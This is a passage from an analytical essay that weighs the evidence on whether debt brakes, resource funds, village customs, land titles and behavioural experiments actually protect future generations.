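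The two estimates are hard to reconcile. If the budget improved by 3.6% of GDP every year, debt should have been roughly 18 points lower after five years. Adjustments for the business cycle and different comparison countries could explain part of the gap, but the gap is still a reason not to rely on the exact size of either result. Salvi and colleagues' study period also includes the 2008 financial crisis, which hit many countries' budgets harder than Switzerland's. *The Swiss debt brake after one decade* attributes most of the Swiss record to favourable outside conditions, and calculates that the brake would have forced the government into painful cuts if the economy had not recovered in 2004.

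Even so, this is better evidence of changed conduct than generational accounting or the Australian reports provide. The brake sets a ceiling for each budget, and debt fell relative to a plausible comparison. Salvi and colleagues think that the referendum helped politicians to enforce the brake, so the result is hard to transfer to other countries. The referendum also brings back the selection problem, because an electorate that votes by 85% for a borrowing limit might have punished large deficits without one.

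### Germany's debt brake and investment

Germany added a debt brake to its constitution in 2009. It limits the federal government's structural deficit, the part that does not come from the business cycle, to 0.35% of GDP. Public debt fell from about 80% of GDP in 2010 to about 60% in 2019. *Evaluating the Effects of the German Debt Brake* (Langer, Hassib and colleagues, 2025) compares the country with a "synthetic Germany" built from other countries' data and attributes the improvement mainly to the brake. The economy was also growing steadily in those years and interest rates were very low, so the result depends heavily on whether the synthetic Germany had similarly favourable conditions.

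The most common objection to such rules is that they protect future people from debt but may deprive them of things worth more than the debt. Suppose a government borrows 100 million at 2% interest to build a flood barrier that prevents 5 million of damage a year. Later taxpayers pay 2 million a year in interest and avoid losing 5 million. An official who applies a borrowing limit counts the loan but not the barrier. Ministers who must cut spending also tend to cut investment first, because few voters notice when a bridge goes unrepaired.

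Germany's fiscal rule exempted investment before 2009. Pfeil and Feld explain that lawmakers dropped the exemption because investment is hard to define and governments are tempted to apply the word to everyday spending.

Researchers disagree about how much investment the brake has prevented. Langer and colleagues find no robust reduction, "at least on the federal level", which leaves open whether investment fell in the towns and states that build most schools and local roads. *The Economic Consequences of Fiscal Rules*, a survey of research on many countries, doesn't find that rules reduce public investment either, though it calls for more research on creative accounting. Feld co-wrote Langer's study, as well as one of the two Swiss studies and an earlier German study that reached a similar conclusion about investment. *Die Schuldenbremse* (2024) replies to the earlier German study, applying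 a modified version of its method and disputing its results.

Germany's debt brake more clearly affected particular decisions. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court enforced it, ruling that the government could not move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. Within weeks ministers ended the subsidy for electric cars early and cut other programmes, and the budget dispute helped bring down the coalition a year later. It is less clear whether future generations gained, because they will inherit less debt but may also inherit a warmer climate.

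In March 2025 the outgoing parliament loosened the debt brake by exempting most defence spending and creating a separate €500 billion debt-financed fund for infrastructure and climate protection. The parties in favour acted before the newly elected parliament convened because they would no longer have a two-thirds majority in it. Some of the money will go to bridges and railways that last for generations. Much of the rest will go to weapons, which mainly protect people alive now, although losing a war would also harm their grandchildren.

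A commission of fifteen politicians and experts failed to agree on a lasting reform of Germany's debt brake. According to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Reform der Schuldenbremse*, most members still considered a limit on the structural deficit useful and wanted defence spending back under it eventually. The conservative side wanted to keep the 0.35% limits for the federal government and the states while debt exceeds 60% of GDP. Members close to the Social Democrats wanted to allow extra borrowing of 0.8% of GDP a year for investment. *Expertenkommission legt zwei Reformmodelle für Schuldenbremse vor* (2026), a news agency report, put Germany's debt at 63.5% of GDP and heading towards 80%.

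The two-thirds requirement protected the debt brake for almost sixteen years, until large parties on both sides wanted to spend more. Most promises about borrowing don't last that long. Because of the brake, those parties also had to change the constitution in public, which an ordinary budget would not have required.

### Norway's oil fund

Unlike debt limits, which restrain what a government takes from later generations, a resource fund is meant to leave them something. Oil income is well suited to saving because each barrel can be sold only once. Norway's parliament created a petroleum fund in 1990, but the budget was in deficit and the government made no deposit until 1996. By law, the state's net income from oil and gas goes into the fund, which invests it abroad. The government can withdraw money only with parliament's approval.

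In 2001 the government and parliament agreed on a spending rule. Over time, governments should withdraw no more than the fund's expected real return, which they estimated at 4% a year and revised to 3% in 2017. If the fund is worth 20 trillion kroner, the government may withdraw about 600 billion a year, and the capital should keep its value for later generations. Governments can withdraw more in a recession and less in a boom.

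They exceeded 4% in the first few years and again around the financial crisis, but have usually stayed below the limit since. When gas prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Norway saved most of the windfall. The fund passed 20 trillion kroner (about $2 trillion) in 2025, for a population of 5.6 million. Norway's policy has moved further from text to outcome than any other in this section, because the money exists and later Norwegians can spend its returns.

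The spending rule is a political agreement, and parliament could ignore it in any annual budget without breaking the law. Its survival is therefore hard to explain on the enforcement view. Norway's parties have kept the rule partly because voters and officials accept it, as the persuasion view would predict, but living Norwegians also benefit. The withdrawals pay for more than a fifth of the government's budget. Investing abroad also stops oil money from driving up the currency and harming other exporters, which was one of the original reasons for the fund.

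Britain also found oil under the North Sea, but it set up no national fund and used the revenue for ordinary spending and lower taxes. The comparison suggests that Norway's saving was a choice, though it is an imperfect comparison because Britain had over ten times as many people to share its oil money. Norway's policy doesn't entirely favour future generations, because burning the oil and gas that finance the fund also warms the climate they will live in.

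### Chad's fund for future generations

Chad's fund did not survive, even though it had much stronger outside enforcement. In the late 1990s a group of oil companies wanted to build a pipeline from southern Chad to the coast of Cameroon, with the World Bank involved to reduce the political risk. The Bank feared that Chad's government would waste or steal the revenue, so it made its support conditional on a law dividing up the royalties and dividends in advance. Chad passed the law in January 1999. One-tenth would go into a Future Generations Fund. Most of the rest was for priorities such as health, education and rural development, and a committee that included representatives of civil society had to approve the spending.

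Oil exports began in October 2003. In December 2005, facing rebels and short of money for salaries, President Idriss Déby's government had parliament abolish the Future Generations Fund, which held about $36 million. The new law also added security to the list of priorities and doubled the share of revenue that the government could spend freely.

The World Bank penalised Chad in January 2006 by suspending $124 million in loans and having the London account that received the oil revenue frozen. Déby threatened to stop the flow of oil. By July the two sides had reached a new agreement, which committed Chad to spending 70% of its budget on reducing poverty but did not restore the fund. In 2008 Chad repaid the Bank's pipeline loans ahead of schedule, and the Bank withdrew from the project.

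The Bank's threat was most powerful before the pipeline existed, when Chad could not sell its oil without outside help. Once the pipeline was running and oil prices were rising, the government could do without the loans. The law changed decisions for about two years, when money went into the fund, but it left nothing for future generations. Norway's politicians faced no comparable penalty, but they also had no civil war and could already pay their teachers.

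It is also debatable whether Chad should have been saving this way. It was one of the poorest countries in the world, and many children there died before the age of five. A vaccination programme or a village school might have done more for later Chadians than a deposit in a foreign bank. That would be a good argument for closing the fund to pay for clinics, but the government wanted more money for its army.

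South Sudan made its Future Generation Fund harder to abolish by putting it in the 2011 constitution, which requires the national government to pay part of its net oil revenue into the fund. Averchenkova and colleagues report that the fund was still not fully operating as of 2026.

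## Customs of long-term stewardship: can norms hold without a state?

For centuries, villagers near Mount Fuji limited how much grass and wood each household could take from the mountain, though they had no constitutional clause like South Sudan's. Their limits were customs, which are rules that people follow because their community expects it, whether or not a government has enacted them. The limits are a test of whether a norm can last without a state to enforce it.

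### The seventh generation

The best-known custom of this kind belongs to the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, a confederacy of Native American nations from what is now New York State. Campaigners often say that its founding law, the Great Law of Peace, requires leaders to consider how each decision will affect the seventh generation to come.

The written versions of the Great Law contain no seven-generation rule. Haudenosaunee leaders passed the law on from memory for many generations, using belts and strings of shell beads as reminders, before Parker (1916) published the best-known version in *The Constitution of the Five Nations*. In Parker's text, each new chief must also think of people not yet born, "whose faces are yet beneath the surface of the ground". The number seven in the same passage refers to the thickness of the chief's skin, which should be seven spans so that anger and criticism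 cannot get through.

The recorded law therefore includes concern for the unborn but not the seven-generation horizon. The horizon may still be an old teaching, since chiefs could have passed it on separately. Oren Lyons, a leader of the Onondaga, one of the confederacy's nations, wrote in 1980 that considering the seventh generation was among the first mandates given to chiefs. The phrase later became the brand name of Seventh Generation, a company in Vermont. The National Association of Scholars' *Seventh Generation Sustainability* quotes the story behind the name, in which a Native American employee knew a line about "the next seven generations", which she attributed to the Great Law, and her colleagues loved it.

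It is much harder to show that the principle changed decisions. That would require a case in which the council would have chosen differently without it, and none seems to be on record. Many historians think that by the 1640s Haudenosaunee hunters had trapped most of the beaver in their own country to trade for European goods, though others dispute this. In 1701 the Haudenosaunee and their Anishinaabe neighbours made the Dish With One Spoon treaty, under which hunters sharing a territory were to leave enough game for others and for the future. That looks like a long-term rule, but it was also a way to stop fighting over game.

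In 2005 the Onondaga sued New York State over land it had taken from them, and asked the court to have polluted sites cleaned up rather than evict the people living there. This request fits the principle of long-term stewardship, but it was also sensible tactics, because an American court was unlikely to evict a city. Judges dismissed even this milder claim. The Haudenosaunee have controlled so little of their old territory since the 18th century that we can learn almost nothing about their customs from its condition.

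### Sharing a mountain near Mount Fuji

Japan's village commons are much better documented. In 1867 villages still managed in common about half of the country's 25 million hectares of forest and uncultivated mountain plain. McKean, in *Making the Commons Work*, studied Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanaka, three villages north of Mount Fuji, through historical research and interviews with people who remembered the 1920s. Households there depended on the mountain for thatch, fodder, fertiliser and firewood.

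Where a plant was abundant, villagers could collect it whenever they liked, but the rules limited their tools, the size of their sacks and how short they could cut it. Scarcer plants grew in reserves that stayed closed until the headman announced an opening day. In Hirano each household sent one adult to cut thatch, nobody could start before the temple bell rang, and the reserve closed again after two days. For winter fodder, the villagers cut the grass together, tied it into equal bundles and drew lots for them, so nobody gained by cutting faster or knew whose bundle they were tying.

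Rights belonged to households rather than individuals, so a larger family got no extra grass. Villages were also reluctant to let a family split into two households, because that would add another claim on the same mountain.

In Hirano and Nagaike, young men patrolled the commons on horseback. They seized an intruder's harvest, tools and horse, and gave back the tools and horse in return for an apology and a bottle or two of sake. If the apology was poor or the offence serious, the head of his household or his temple priest had to apologise for him and pay more. After that, the village could shun him, cut off his irrigation water and finally banish him. McKean found only one offence in the three villages that led to ostracism. A former headman had cut grass on a compulsory holiday and refused to apologise. His neighbours shunned the family for five or six years, and when his house burned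 down, nobody helped put out the fire.

Minor cheating was common. Just before opening days, the patrols collected more sake than they could drink. During the depression of the 1930s almost everyone in Yamanaka stole wood at night, and witnesses kept quiet because they knew how desperate their neighbours were. The forest survived, partly because the thieves limited what they took and partly because the village could also use a much larger slope nearby.

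### Why small fines were enough

Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, analysed these villages alongside Swiss pastures and Spanish and Philippine irrigation systems. She was a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics for this work. In all these places people mostly obeyed the rules, although the fines were usually a small fraction of what they could gain by cheating. A simple extension of her reasoning shows how that can happen. Breaking a rule pays if

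B − pS > C

where B is the gain from breaking it, C is the gain from obeying, p is the chance of getting caught and S is the total penalty. Suppose a villager can sneak in early and cut thatch worth 100, or wait for opening day and cut 60. If the patrol catches half of all intruders and fines them 10, sneaking in brings 95 on average, so he does it. If the patrol also confiscates the thatch, S rises to 110 and sneaking in brings only 45.

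In this example the penalty works as long as the patrol catches more than about 36% of intruders. Closing a reserve makes that easier, because a guard doesn't have to inspect anyone's sack to spot an intruder. Ostrom adds that guards must gain enough from guarding to keep doing it. The young men in Hirano got sake and prestige, and in other places farmers watched one another while waiting for their turn to use the water. Seeing that others obey also makes people more willing to obey, since nobody wants to be the only one making a sacrifice.

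Custom therefore did not work by goodwill alone. It had an enforcement mechanism, as the more successful treaties did, but neighbours ran it.

The state also had some role in Japan. The Tokugawa government, which ruled from the early 1600s until 1867, put every household into a group of five to ten that shared responsibility for its members' taxes and offences. McKean has little doubt that this harsh system helped villages enforce their rules about the commons, but she also concludes that regulation of a commons need not come from outside.

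The state mattered most for the longest commitments. Lords and villagers signed contracts to divide the proceeds of timber sales up to fifty years ahead, so that both would look after slow-growing trees. McKean thinks such contracts depended on a legal system that could enforce them. Thatch, by contrast, grows back every year, so a villager who spared the young plants would benefit the next autumn. In Nagaike, the village gave two of its 38 households a complete set of new roofs each year. A family could wait almost twenty years for its turn, but its members would still be alive to benefit.

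### Five centuries of cows

On 1 February 1483, 22 men from Törbel, a farming village in the Swiss Alps, formed an association to regulate their shared pasture, forest and waste land. They barred outsiders who bought land in the village from using the shared land. In *What Alpine Peasants Have in Common*, Netting (1976) uses the village archive to trace what happened afterwards.

The most important rule, dating from 1517, was that no citizen could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Cheating was hard because the herdsmen counted the cows on arrival to work out each family's share of the cheese. An official could fine anyone who exceeded the limit and, as Ostrom notes, keep half the money. For timber, the village marked which trees to fell, divided them into equal shares and assigned the shares by lot to teams of three households.

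The rule about cows was still in force when Netting wrote, and Ostrom reports that the land had stayed productive for centuries. Custom changed decisions, and very probably outcomes, for longer than any modern treaty or constitution has lasted. But the villagers were also protecting their own income. If too many cows grazed the pasture, each would soon give less milk, and owners checked on their animals every Sunday. The forest also sheltered the villagers themselves from avalanches.

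The cow limit is a doubtful example of a future-generation norm, since it did not require anyone to act for the sake of the unborn. It shows that a community can restrain itself for five hundred years when each generation benefits from doing so. It is much weaker evidence that a custom could make people seal a waste store that will not start leaking for two centuries. One principle Ostrom found in lasting commons is that most people affected by the rules can help change them, which people not yet born cannot do.

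### Does custom or legal title protect the Amazon?

Indigenous peoples hold large areas of the Brazilian Amazon, and much of this land is still forested. Davi Kopenawa, a Yanomami shaman, told Inter Press Service that his ancestors never devastated the forest because they kept the spirits by their side. But many Indigenous territories are also remote, and some have strong legal protection, so researchers have to separate the effects of these factors from the effect of custom.

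Under Brazil's 1988 constitution, anthropologists identify an Indigenous territory's boundaries, the federal Indigenous agency and the justice minister approve them, and the president then signs a decree giving the community full collective rights. Baragwanath and Bayi (2020), in *Collective property rights reduce deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, used satellite data from 1982 to 2016 to compare forest just inside the borders with forest just outside, a method called regression discontinuity design. Land on the two sides usually has similar soil, rainfall and road access, so a sudden drop in clearing at the border probably comes from the border itself. Baragwanath and Bayi also used the timing of the president's decree, which they argue was unrelated to how fast each forest was disappearing.

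ENN's *Indigenous property rights protect the Amazon rainforest* reports that deforestation was on average 66% lower just inside the borders of Indigenous territories with full property rights than just outside. Territories without full rights showed no such drop at the border.

The communities and their customs existed before the president signed anything, so the 66% estimates what legal title adds to custom, not what custom does alone. Near the borders, where loggers and ranchers arrive first, custom without title made no detectable difference. This is unsurprising, because most of the intruders do not share the custom and so are not bound by it.

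The estimate could be too high if land title led loggers to move from inside the boundary to outside it. Suppose each side would lose 20 hectares without title, and title moves 5 hectares of clearing from inside to outside. The inside then loses 15 hectares and the outside 25, so the loss is 40% lower inside even though no forest has been saved overall.

*Indigenous Land Rights and Deforestation* (BenYishay, Heuser and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study, found no effect of land title on forests. It examined a programme that marked out the lands of 106 communities between 1995 and 2008. Their forests did no better than those of similar communities still waiting, even where the programme also paid for surveillance. The result may differ from Baragwanath and Bayi's because BenYishay and colleagues measured the effect from when boundaries were marked, while Baragwanath and Bayi measured it from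 the president's decree, which comes later. But 81 of the 106 communities had completed the whole process by the end of the programme, so this difference in timing probably does not explain the disagreement.

BenYishay and colleagues also found that the communities would have lost little forest even without legal title to their land. That fits Kopenawa's explanation, but the communities' remoteness would explain it equally well.

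Evidence from elsewhere mostly suggests that legal title helps protect forests. In Benin, officials marked out and registered about 70,000 customary landholdings in randomly chosen villages, and forest loss fell there compared with other villages. *Land tenure drives Brazil’s deforestation rates across socio-environmental contexts* estimates that leaving land untitled or undesignated raised deforestation by about 12–23% compared with other kinds of tenure, including private ownership. Some of the benefit of title therefore doesn't depend on Indigenous custom. But *Land tenure regimes influenced long-term restoration gains and reversals* finds that Indigenous lands in Brazil's Atlantic Forest regained more forest over the long term than similar private properties. Private owners have title too, so something else about the Indigenous lands must explain the difference, and custom is a plausible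 explanation.

Berman, Couttenier and Soubeyran (2025), in *The Cultural Roots of Deforestation in Africa*, tested the effect of culture more directly. They used folklore to measure how important forests are to different ethnic groups in sub-Saharan Africa, then followed deforestation from 2001 to 2021 as national leaders changed. When a leader came from a group with little or no forest folklore, deforestation rose in that group's homeland. When forests were prominent in the group's stories, the pattern reversed.

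This is unusual evidence that inherited culture affects what happens to forests. But the effect appears when a member of the group takes over the government, so it doesn't show that custom works without a state. Groups with many forest stories may also earn more of their living from standing forest, so a leader who spares the trees may be following economic interest as much as culture.

### The customs nobody can study

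Ostrom chose the Japanese and Swiss villages because both their rules and their resources had lasted. This suited her aim of learning how lasting commons work, but it introduces survivorship bias, which makes custom look more reliable than it is.

Suppose 1,000 mountain villages shared pastures in 1500. Custom limited grazing in 400 of them but not in the other 600. Five centuries later, 40 pastures in the first group and 60 in the second are still in good condition. A researcher looking for old pastures governed by custom will find 40, all of them successes. Yet one pasture in ten survived in each group, so custom made no difference. If 200 of the first group's pastures had survived, custom would have had a large effect, but the researcher would still find only successes. The researcher can distinguish these cases only by also counting the pastures that failed, and few of those have village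 records covering the whole five centuries.

Ostrom knew this and devoted a later chapter of the book to failures. In *Reformulating the Commons*, Ostrom (2000) also says that many communities fail to stop the overuse of their forests and fisheries. Her failed cases help to show which rules matter, but not how often communities succeed.

The Japanese record can mislead in a similar way. Ostrom quotes an earlier remark by McKean that she had not yet found a commons that suffered ecological destruction "while it was still a commons". McKean acknowledges in a later chapter that some were seriously degraded. Others dropped out of the count because villagers divided them up or the government took them. Commons now make up about 10% of Japan's forests and grasslands, according to The Japan Times' *Fuji meet wrestles with issues common to commons worldwide* (2013). In 1939 the government seized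 the large slope that Yamanaka shared with other villages, and military exercises damaged it, which the villagers' patrols could not prevent even though they could stop neighbours from cutting plants.

Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand in the 13th century and found nine species of moa, flightless birds that bred slowly and had never met human hunters. The largest weighed more than 200 kilograms. Within about two centuries, all nine species were extinct. Any customs of restraint the settlers brought with them did not save the moa. They may well have had such customs, since both Māori and people elsewhere in Polynesia use the word rāhui for a temporary ban on taking food from a place.

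Māori restraints on harvesting seem to have grown stronger after the extinction of the moa, a loss that became proverbial. Chiefs placed rāhui, or temporary bans, on fishing grounds and forests until they recovered, and anyone who broke a ban risked both supernatural harm and retaliation from the people who had imposed it. Japanese villages also tightened their rules after the building of castles and cities stripped many forests in the 17th century, but those forests, unlike the moa, could recover.

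It is hard to tell how much the later Māori customs achieved. The birds and fish still plentiful by then had already survived two centuries of hunting, so some would probably have lasted without new restraint.

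## Experiments: does thinking of future people change costly choices?

We can't observe how many more birds would have died out in New Zealand without rāhui, but an experiment can include a comparison group. Researchers randomly assign some people to think about future generations and leave the others alone. Apart from this prompt, the two groups differ only by chance, which removes the selection effect that weakens most of the evidence from treaties, constitutions and villages. But the sacrifices in these experiments are small, and the "future people" are usually other participants who take part later.

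### A game in which the next group cannot reply

Hauser, Rand and colleagues designed a game of this kind for *Cooperating with the future* (2014). Five players form a "generation" and share a pool of 100 units, which they can turn into money. Each player takes between 0 and 20 units. If the five take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills to 100 for the next five players. If they take more, the pool does not refill and all later generations get nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another will follow, so a game lasts five generations on average.

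If all five players take 20 units, they earn 100 between them and leave nothing. If the five players in every generation take 10 each, five generations earn 250 in total. But a player who wants only money should always take 20, because the people this hurts come later and can't retaliate.

When players decided individually, 68% took 10 units or fewer. Yet only 4 of the 18 games that went on to a second generation still had a pool. Two pools were left for the third generation and none for the fourth. In most groups, a minority of greedy players used up what the others had tried to save.

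In another version, each player proposed an amount and all five received the median proposal. All 20 pools in this version lasted until their games ended. Some simple arithmetic shows why the vote made such a difference. Suppose that cooperative players always choose 10 units and the rest choose 20. If 68% of players are cooperative, the chance that all five in a group are is

0.68⁵ ≈ 0.15

Without a vote, the pool survives only in that case. With a vote, three cooperative players out of five are enough, and the chance of that is

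10(0.68)³(0.32)² + 5(0.68)⁴(0.32) + (0.68)⁵ ≈ 0.81

The vote also raised the share of cooperative players to 88%, probably because players no longer had to fear that someone else would make their sacrifice pointless. At 88%, a pool has about a 99% chance of surviving each generation.

The vote worked only when it bound all five players. When it bound three and left the other two free, most pools soon ran out. In simulations based on the players' choices, 1.5% of pools survived fifteen generations under this partial vote, compared with 84% under the full one. Hauser and colleagues liken the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, which set targets for only some countries.

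Nobody told these players to act for the sake of later ones, so the experiment does not test a future-generation norm. But it suggests that many people already care somewhat about their successors and mainly need a way to restrain those who don't. This fits the enforcement view, though a selfish majority would have voted to empty the pool. The players were also giving up small sums in an online game, and a majority might vote differently about its pensions.

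Weaker forms of enforcement help less. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) let players punish members of their own generation, which was only partly successful in getting groups to provide for later ones. Self-interest can help too. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some players a 50% chance of inheriting the resource themselves. These players generally left more, much as the cow owners of Törbel looked after a pasture they expected to use again.

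### One player speaks for later groups

Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tested something closer to a norm in *Negotiating with the future*. Groups of three students at Kochi University of Technology in Japan had up to ten minutes to choose between Option A, which paid the group 3,600 yen, and Option B, which paid 2,700 yen. The members then divided the money among themselves. If a group chose A, both options became worth 900 yen less for the next group and every group after it. If it chose B, the amounts stayed the same for the next group.

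| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All choose A | 3,600 | 2,700 | 1,800 | 900 | 0 | 9,000 |
| All choose B | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 13,500 |

In some groups, one member drew a card with an instruction to negotiate on behalf of later groups. The researchers call this person an "imaginary future generation". The representative could argue but had no veto, like most public offices that represent future generations. The representative also had a reason to choose A, since their own pay still came out of the group's money.

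Seven of the 25 groups without a representative (28%) chose the sustainable option, compared with 21 of the 35 groups with one (60%). The representatives seem to have persuaded other members as well as following their own instruction. Just before the decision, 54% of the other members in their groups favoured the sustainable option, compared with 28% of people in groups without a representative.

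The effective sample is smaller than 60 groups, because the groups belonged to only 12 chains and each group could be influenced by the earlier choices in its chain, which were visible on a whiteboard. If we treat each chain as a single observation and randomly reassign which chains had representatives, a gap at least this large in either direction appears about one time in twenty. The result is probably not due to chance, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

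Kamijo and colleagues also warn that students may have done what they thought their professors wanted. The sustainable option cost each student only about 300 yen ($3), and the students could see their successors in the waiting room.

The method has not worked everywhere. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) say in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* that adding an imaginary future person to a group was ineffective among the general public in Bangladesh. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes* that the same research found an effect in the countryside but little in the city. Either way, we can't assume that people elsewhere will respond as the students in Kochi did.

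Later experiments have made the successors more distant. Baumgartner, Guizar Rosales and Knoch (2023), in *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior*, had students in Bern play for Swiss francs in groups of four. In some rounds, if a group took too much, another group playing about a week later earned 80% less. Students who treated the later group better had stronger connections between brain regions associated with perspective-taking and self-control. This helps explain why people differ, but it doesn't show whether a rule or an exercise could change their behaviour.

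### Whose future people?

The results in Bangladesh led researchers to try another approach, in which everyone considers the choice from the next generation's position before deciding. Shahen and colleagues tested a version for individuals. Participants first said what they would want the current generation to do if they belonged to the next one, and then made their own choice. They did this in 36 situations, which varied in what earlier players had chosen and how soon the resource would run out.

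People who took the next generation's side chose the sustainable option 44.5% of the time, compared with 33.7% for those who simply chose. Taking the next generation's side helped most when the resource was close to running out, when people otherwise became more selfish. But the 3,492 choices came from only 97 people, and a comparison of one overall rate per person found no significant difference at the 5% level. A regression that allowed for participants' general willingness to share gave a larger and clearer effect of about 16 percentage points.

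Who the future people are also matters. Imada, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, divided 1,393 people into two groups according to whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. They then told some participants which group their successors would belong to. Participants chose the sustainable option 58% of the time when their successors belonged to their own group, 49% when they knew nothing about their successors, and 41% when their successors belonged to the other group.

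The sacrifice in this experiment was worth 45 pence, and only one participant in ten received any bonus. But if a preference for Klee can shift choices by 17 points, nationality might too. In a second study, Imada and colleagues asked 1,781 people in Japan to imagine playing the same game with successors who were Japanese, Chinese or of unknown nationality. They found the same pattern, though no money was at stake. A fund for future Norwegians may therefore be easier to defend than a carbon tax, which benefits future people everywhere.

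### Support for policies that cost money

In late 2021, Kuo and colleagues surveyed 950 people in Taiwan about carbon taxes. They asked a random half to imagine taking a time machine to 2050, describe the air, the scenery and people's lives, and then return to the present as "a representative for future generations". All respondents then compared four carbon taxes with a policy without one.

People who had made the imaginary journey were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer each tax. All four taxes would add NT$11,000 a year to a person's electricity bills, but three were not obviously a sacrifice, because two would also pay back NT$80,000 or NT$100,000 per person and a third would reduce other taxes. The fourth is the better test, because the treasury would keep all the money and the economy would shrink slightly. Support for it rose about as much as support for the others.

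However, the survey told people that they represented future generations just before asking what they preferred, so some may have given the answer that suited the role. Everyone received the same NT$50 voucher whatever they chose. Kuo and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which the imaginary future generation did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations.

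Agneman, Henriks and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, used a less direct prompt with 1,615 adults in Sweden. They told a random half roughly how many descendants each could expect over the next 250 years. These participants then divided imaginary resources between people living today and people in 2100, 2300 and 2500. On average, they gave less to generations further in the future.

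All the participants also rated four climate policies that would make flights, food, fuel and clothes more expensive. They saw how much each policy would cost them personally, based on what they already spent. Those who had already done the exercise rated the policies about 0.4 points higher on a ten-point scale. In an exploratory analysis, the effect appeared among women and nonbinary people but not among men. Agneman and colleagues separated the exercise from the climate questions, which makes it harder for participants to guess the expected answer, but participants still paid nothing for supporting the policies.

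People who want to leave something behind tend to give more money, but the link is weak. Zha, Li and Zhang (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation*, asked 505 people in China to divide a 10-yuan participation fee between themselves and a donation. The correlation between wanting to leave something behind and the amount donated was 0.24, so the motive accounts for about 6% of the variation in donations. The researchers did not assign the motive at random, so even this weak link may partly reflect general generosity.

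### A letter to a child in 63 countries

The largest experiment measured both what people said they supported and what they did. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways to encourage climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. In one, participants wrote a letter for a young child they knew to read as an adult in 2055, describing what they were doing now to protect the climate. A control group read a literary passage instead.

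Participants then rated nine climate policies, including higher carbon taxes, from 0 to 100. The letter raised average support by 2.6 points, the largest gain of the 11 interventions, with a 94% chance that the true effect lay between 2.0 and 3.2. Average support across the countries was already about 72, so the letter slightly strengthened a majority opinion. Unlike most of the other interventions, it also raised support among many people who doubted climate change.

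At the end, participants could do tedious work to plant real trees. They searched rows of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and each page they finished, up to eight, paid for one tree. None of the 11 interventions increased this work on average, and the letter appeared to reduce it.

The letter may have lowered tree planting because writing it used up time. Vlasceanu and colleagues point out that the interventions that lowered tree planting were also those that took longest. Suppose people set aside ten minutes for the intervention and the trees, and each page of numbers takes one minute. Someone who spends two minutes on the literary passage has time for all eight pages, but someone who spends five minutes on the letter has time for only five, even if the letter has made them care more about the future.

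When the researchers adjusted for the time people had spent, five of the interventions seemed to increase tree planting, but the letter was not one of them. The adjustment is uncertain because participants partly chose how long to spend. Someone who writes a long letter may be more patient than someone who writes a short one, so comparing people who took the same time partly undoes the random assignment. The time spent writing is a good reason not to conclude that the letter made people less willing to act, but it isn't evidence that the letter made them more willing.

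The task would also have missed some positive effects, because about half of all participants completed all eight pages and could not have planted more trees however strongly the letter had moved them. People who had just supported climate policies may also have felt they had done enough. Vlasceanu and colleagues doubt this, because those who supported policies more also planted more trees. But that comparison is between different people, so it doesn't show how supporting a policy affected any one of them.

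In a related study, neither academics nor members of the public predicted the effects on tree planting better than simply assuming that nothing would work. Designers of such exercises should therefore measure behaviour instead of assuming that it will follow opinion.

The gain in policy support could still be useful, because a government is more likely to adopt a climate policy that the public supports, and a few points could decide a close referendum. The letter also takes only five minutes to write. But the participants answered soon after writing it, and the experiment did not test whether the effect lasted until an election.

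The letter was also addressed to a child who was already alive and whom the participant knew, so the experiment is better evidence about affection for particular children than about a duty to people not yet born. Given the results with the Klee and Kandinsky groups, a letter to an unknown person in 2155 might well have a smaller effect.

### Residents of 2050 in Yahaba

Tatsuyoshi Saijo, an economist who helped run the experiment in Kochi, and his colleagues have used imaginary future generations in Japanese local government. The best-known case is Yahaba, a commuter town of about 27,000 people in the north of the main island. In early 2017, organisers invited 1,000 randomly chosen residents to discuss public housing and other public facilities, and accepted the first 26 who agreed to come.

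Four groups met three times. In January they discussed the town as themselves. In February they pretended to have travelled to 2050 at their present age, and wore festival coats as a reminder of whom they represented. In March they could take either point of view, but had to give reasons for their proposals and advice to the next generation.

After the February session, participants rated welfare a less serious problem for the town than they had in January, and population and public finances more serious. By March they agreed more strongly that people living today were responsible for the problems they had discussed. The groups proposed easy-to-maintain housing for elderly people living alone, and opening the town's facilities to people from neighbouring towns to bring in revenue. The proposals did not commit the town to spending anything, and many of them would also suit people alive today.

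The workshops had no comparison group, because all four groups went through the same three sessions. The participants might have changed their minds because they had discussed the subject for longer and learned more about it. Only 20 of the 26 participants completed the final questionnaire, and those who did may have been the most enthusiastic.

An earlier workshop in Yahaba compared groups that discussed the town's future as current residents with groups that discussed it as imaginary future residents. The groups then negotiated a joint plan. The current residents concentrated on solving existing problems, while the future residents wanted to build on the town's local resources. The role changed what people proposed, but we can't tell from the workshop what the town would have done without the exercise.

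Water charges are a harder test, because residents pay now for pipes that will last for decades. In Suita, a city near Osaka, researchers sent questionnaires to 2,000 randomly selected households and asked people to answer both as themselves and as members of a future generation. Respondents were more willing to accept higher charges when they answered as future people. But people in 2050 would not be paying the bills of the 2020s, so a higher charge is easy to accept when answering as one of them. This leaves open whether the same residents would vote for higher charges as their present selves.

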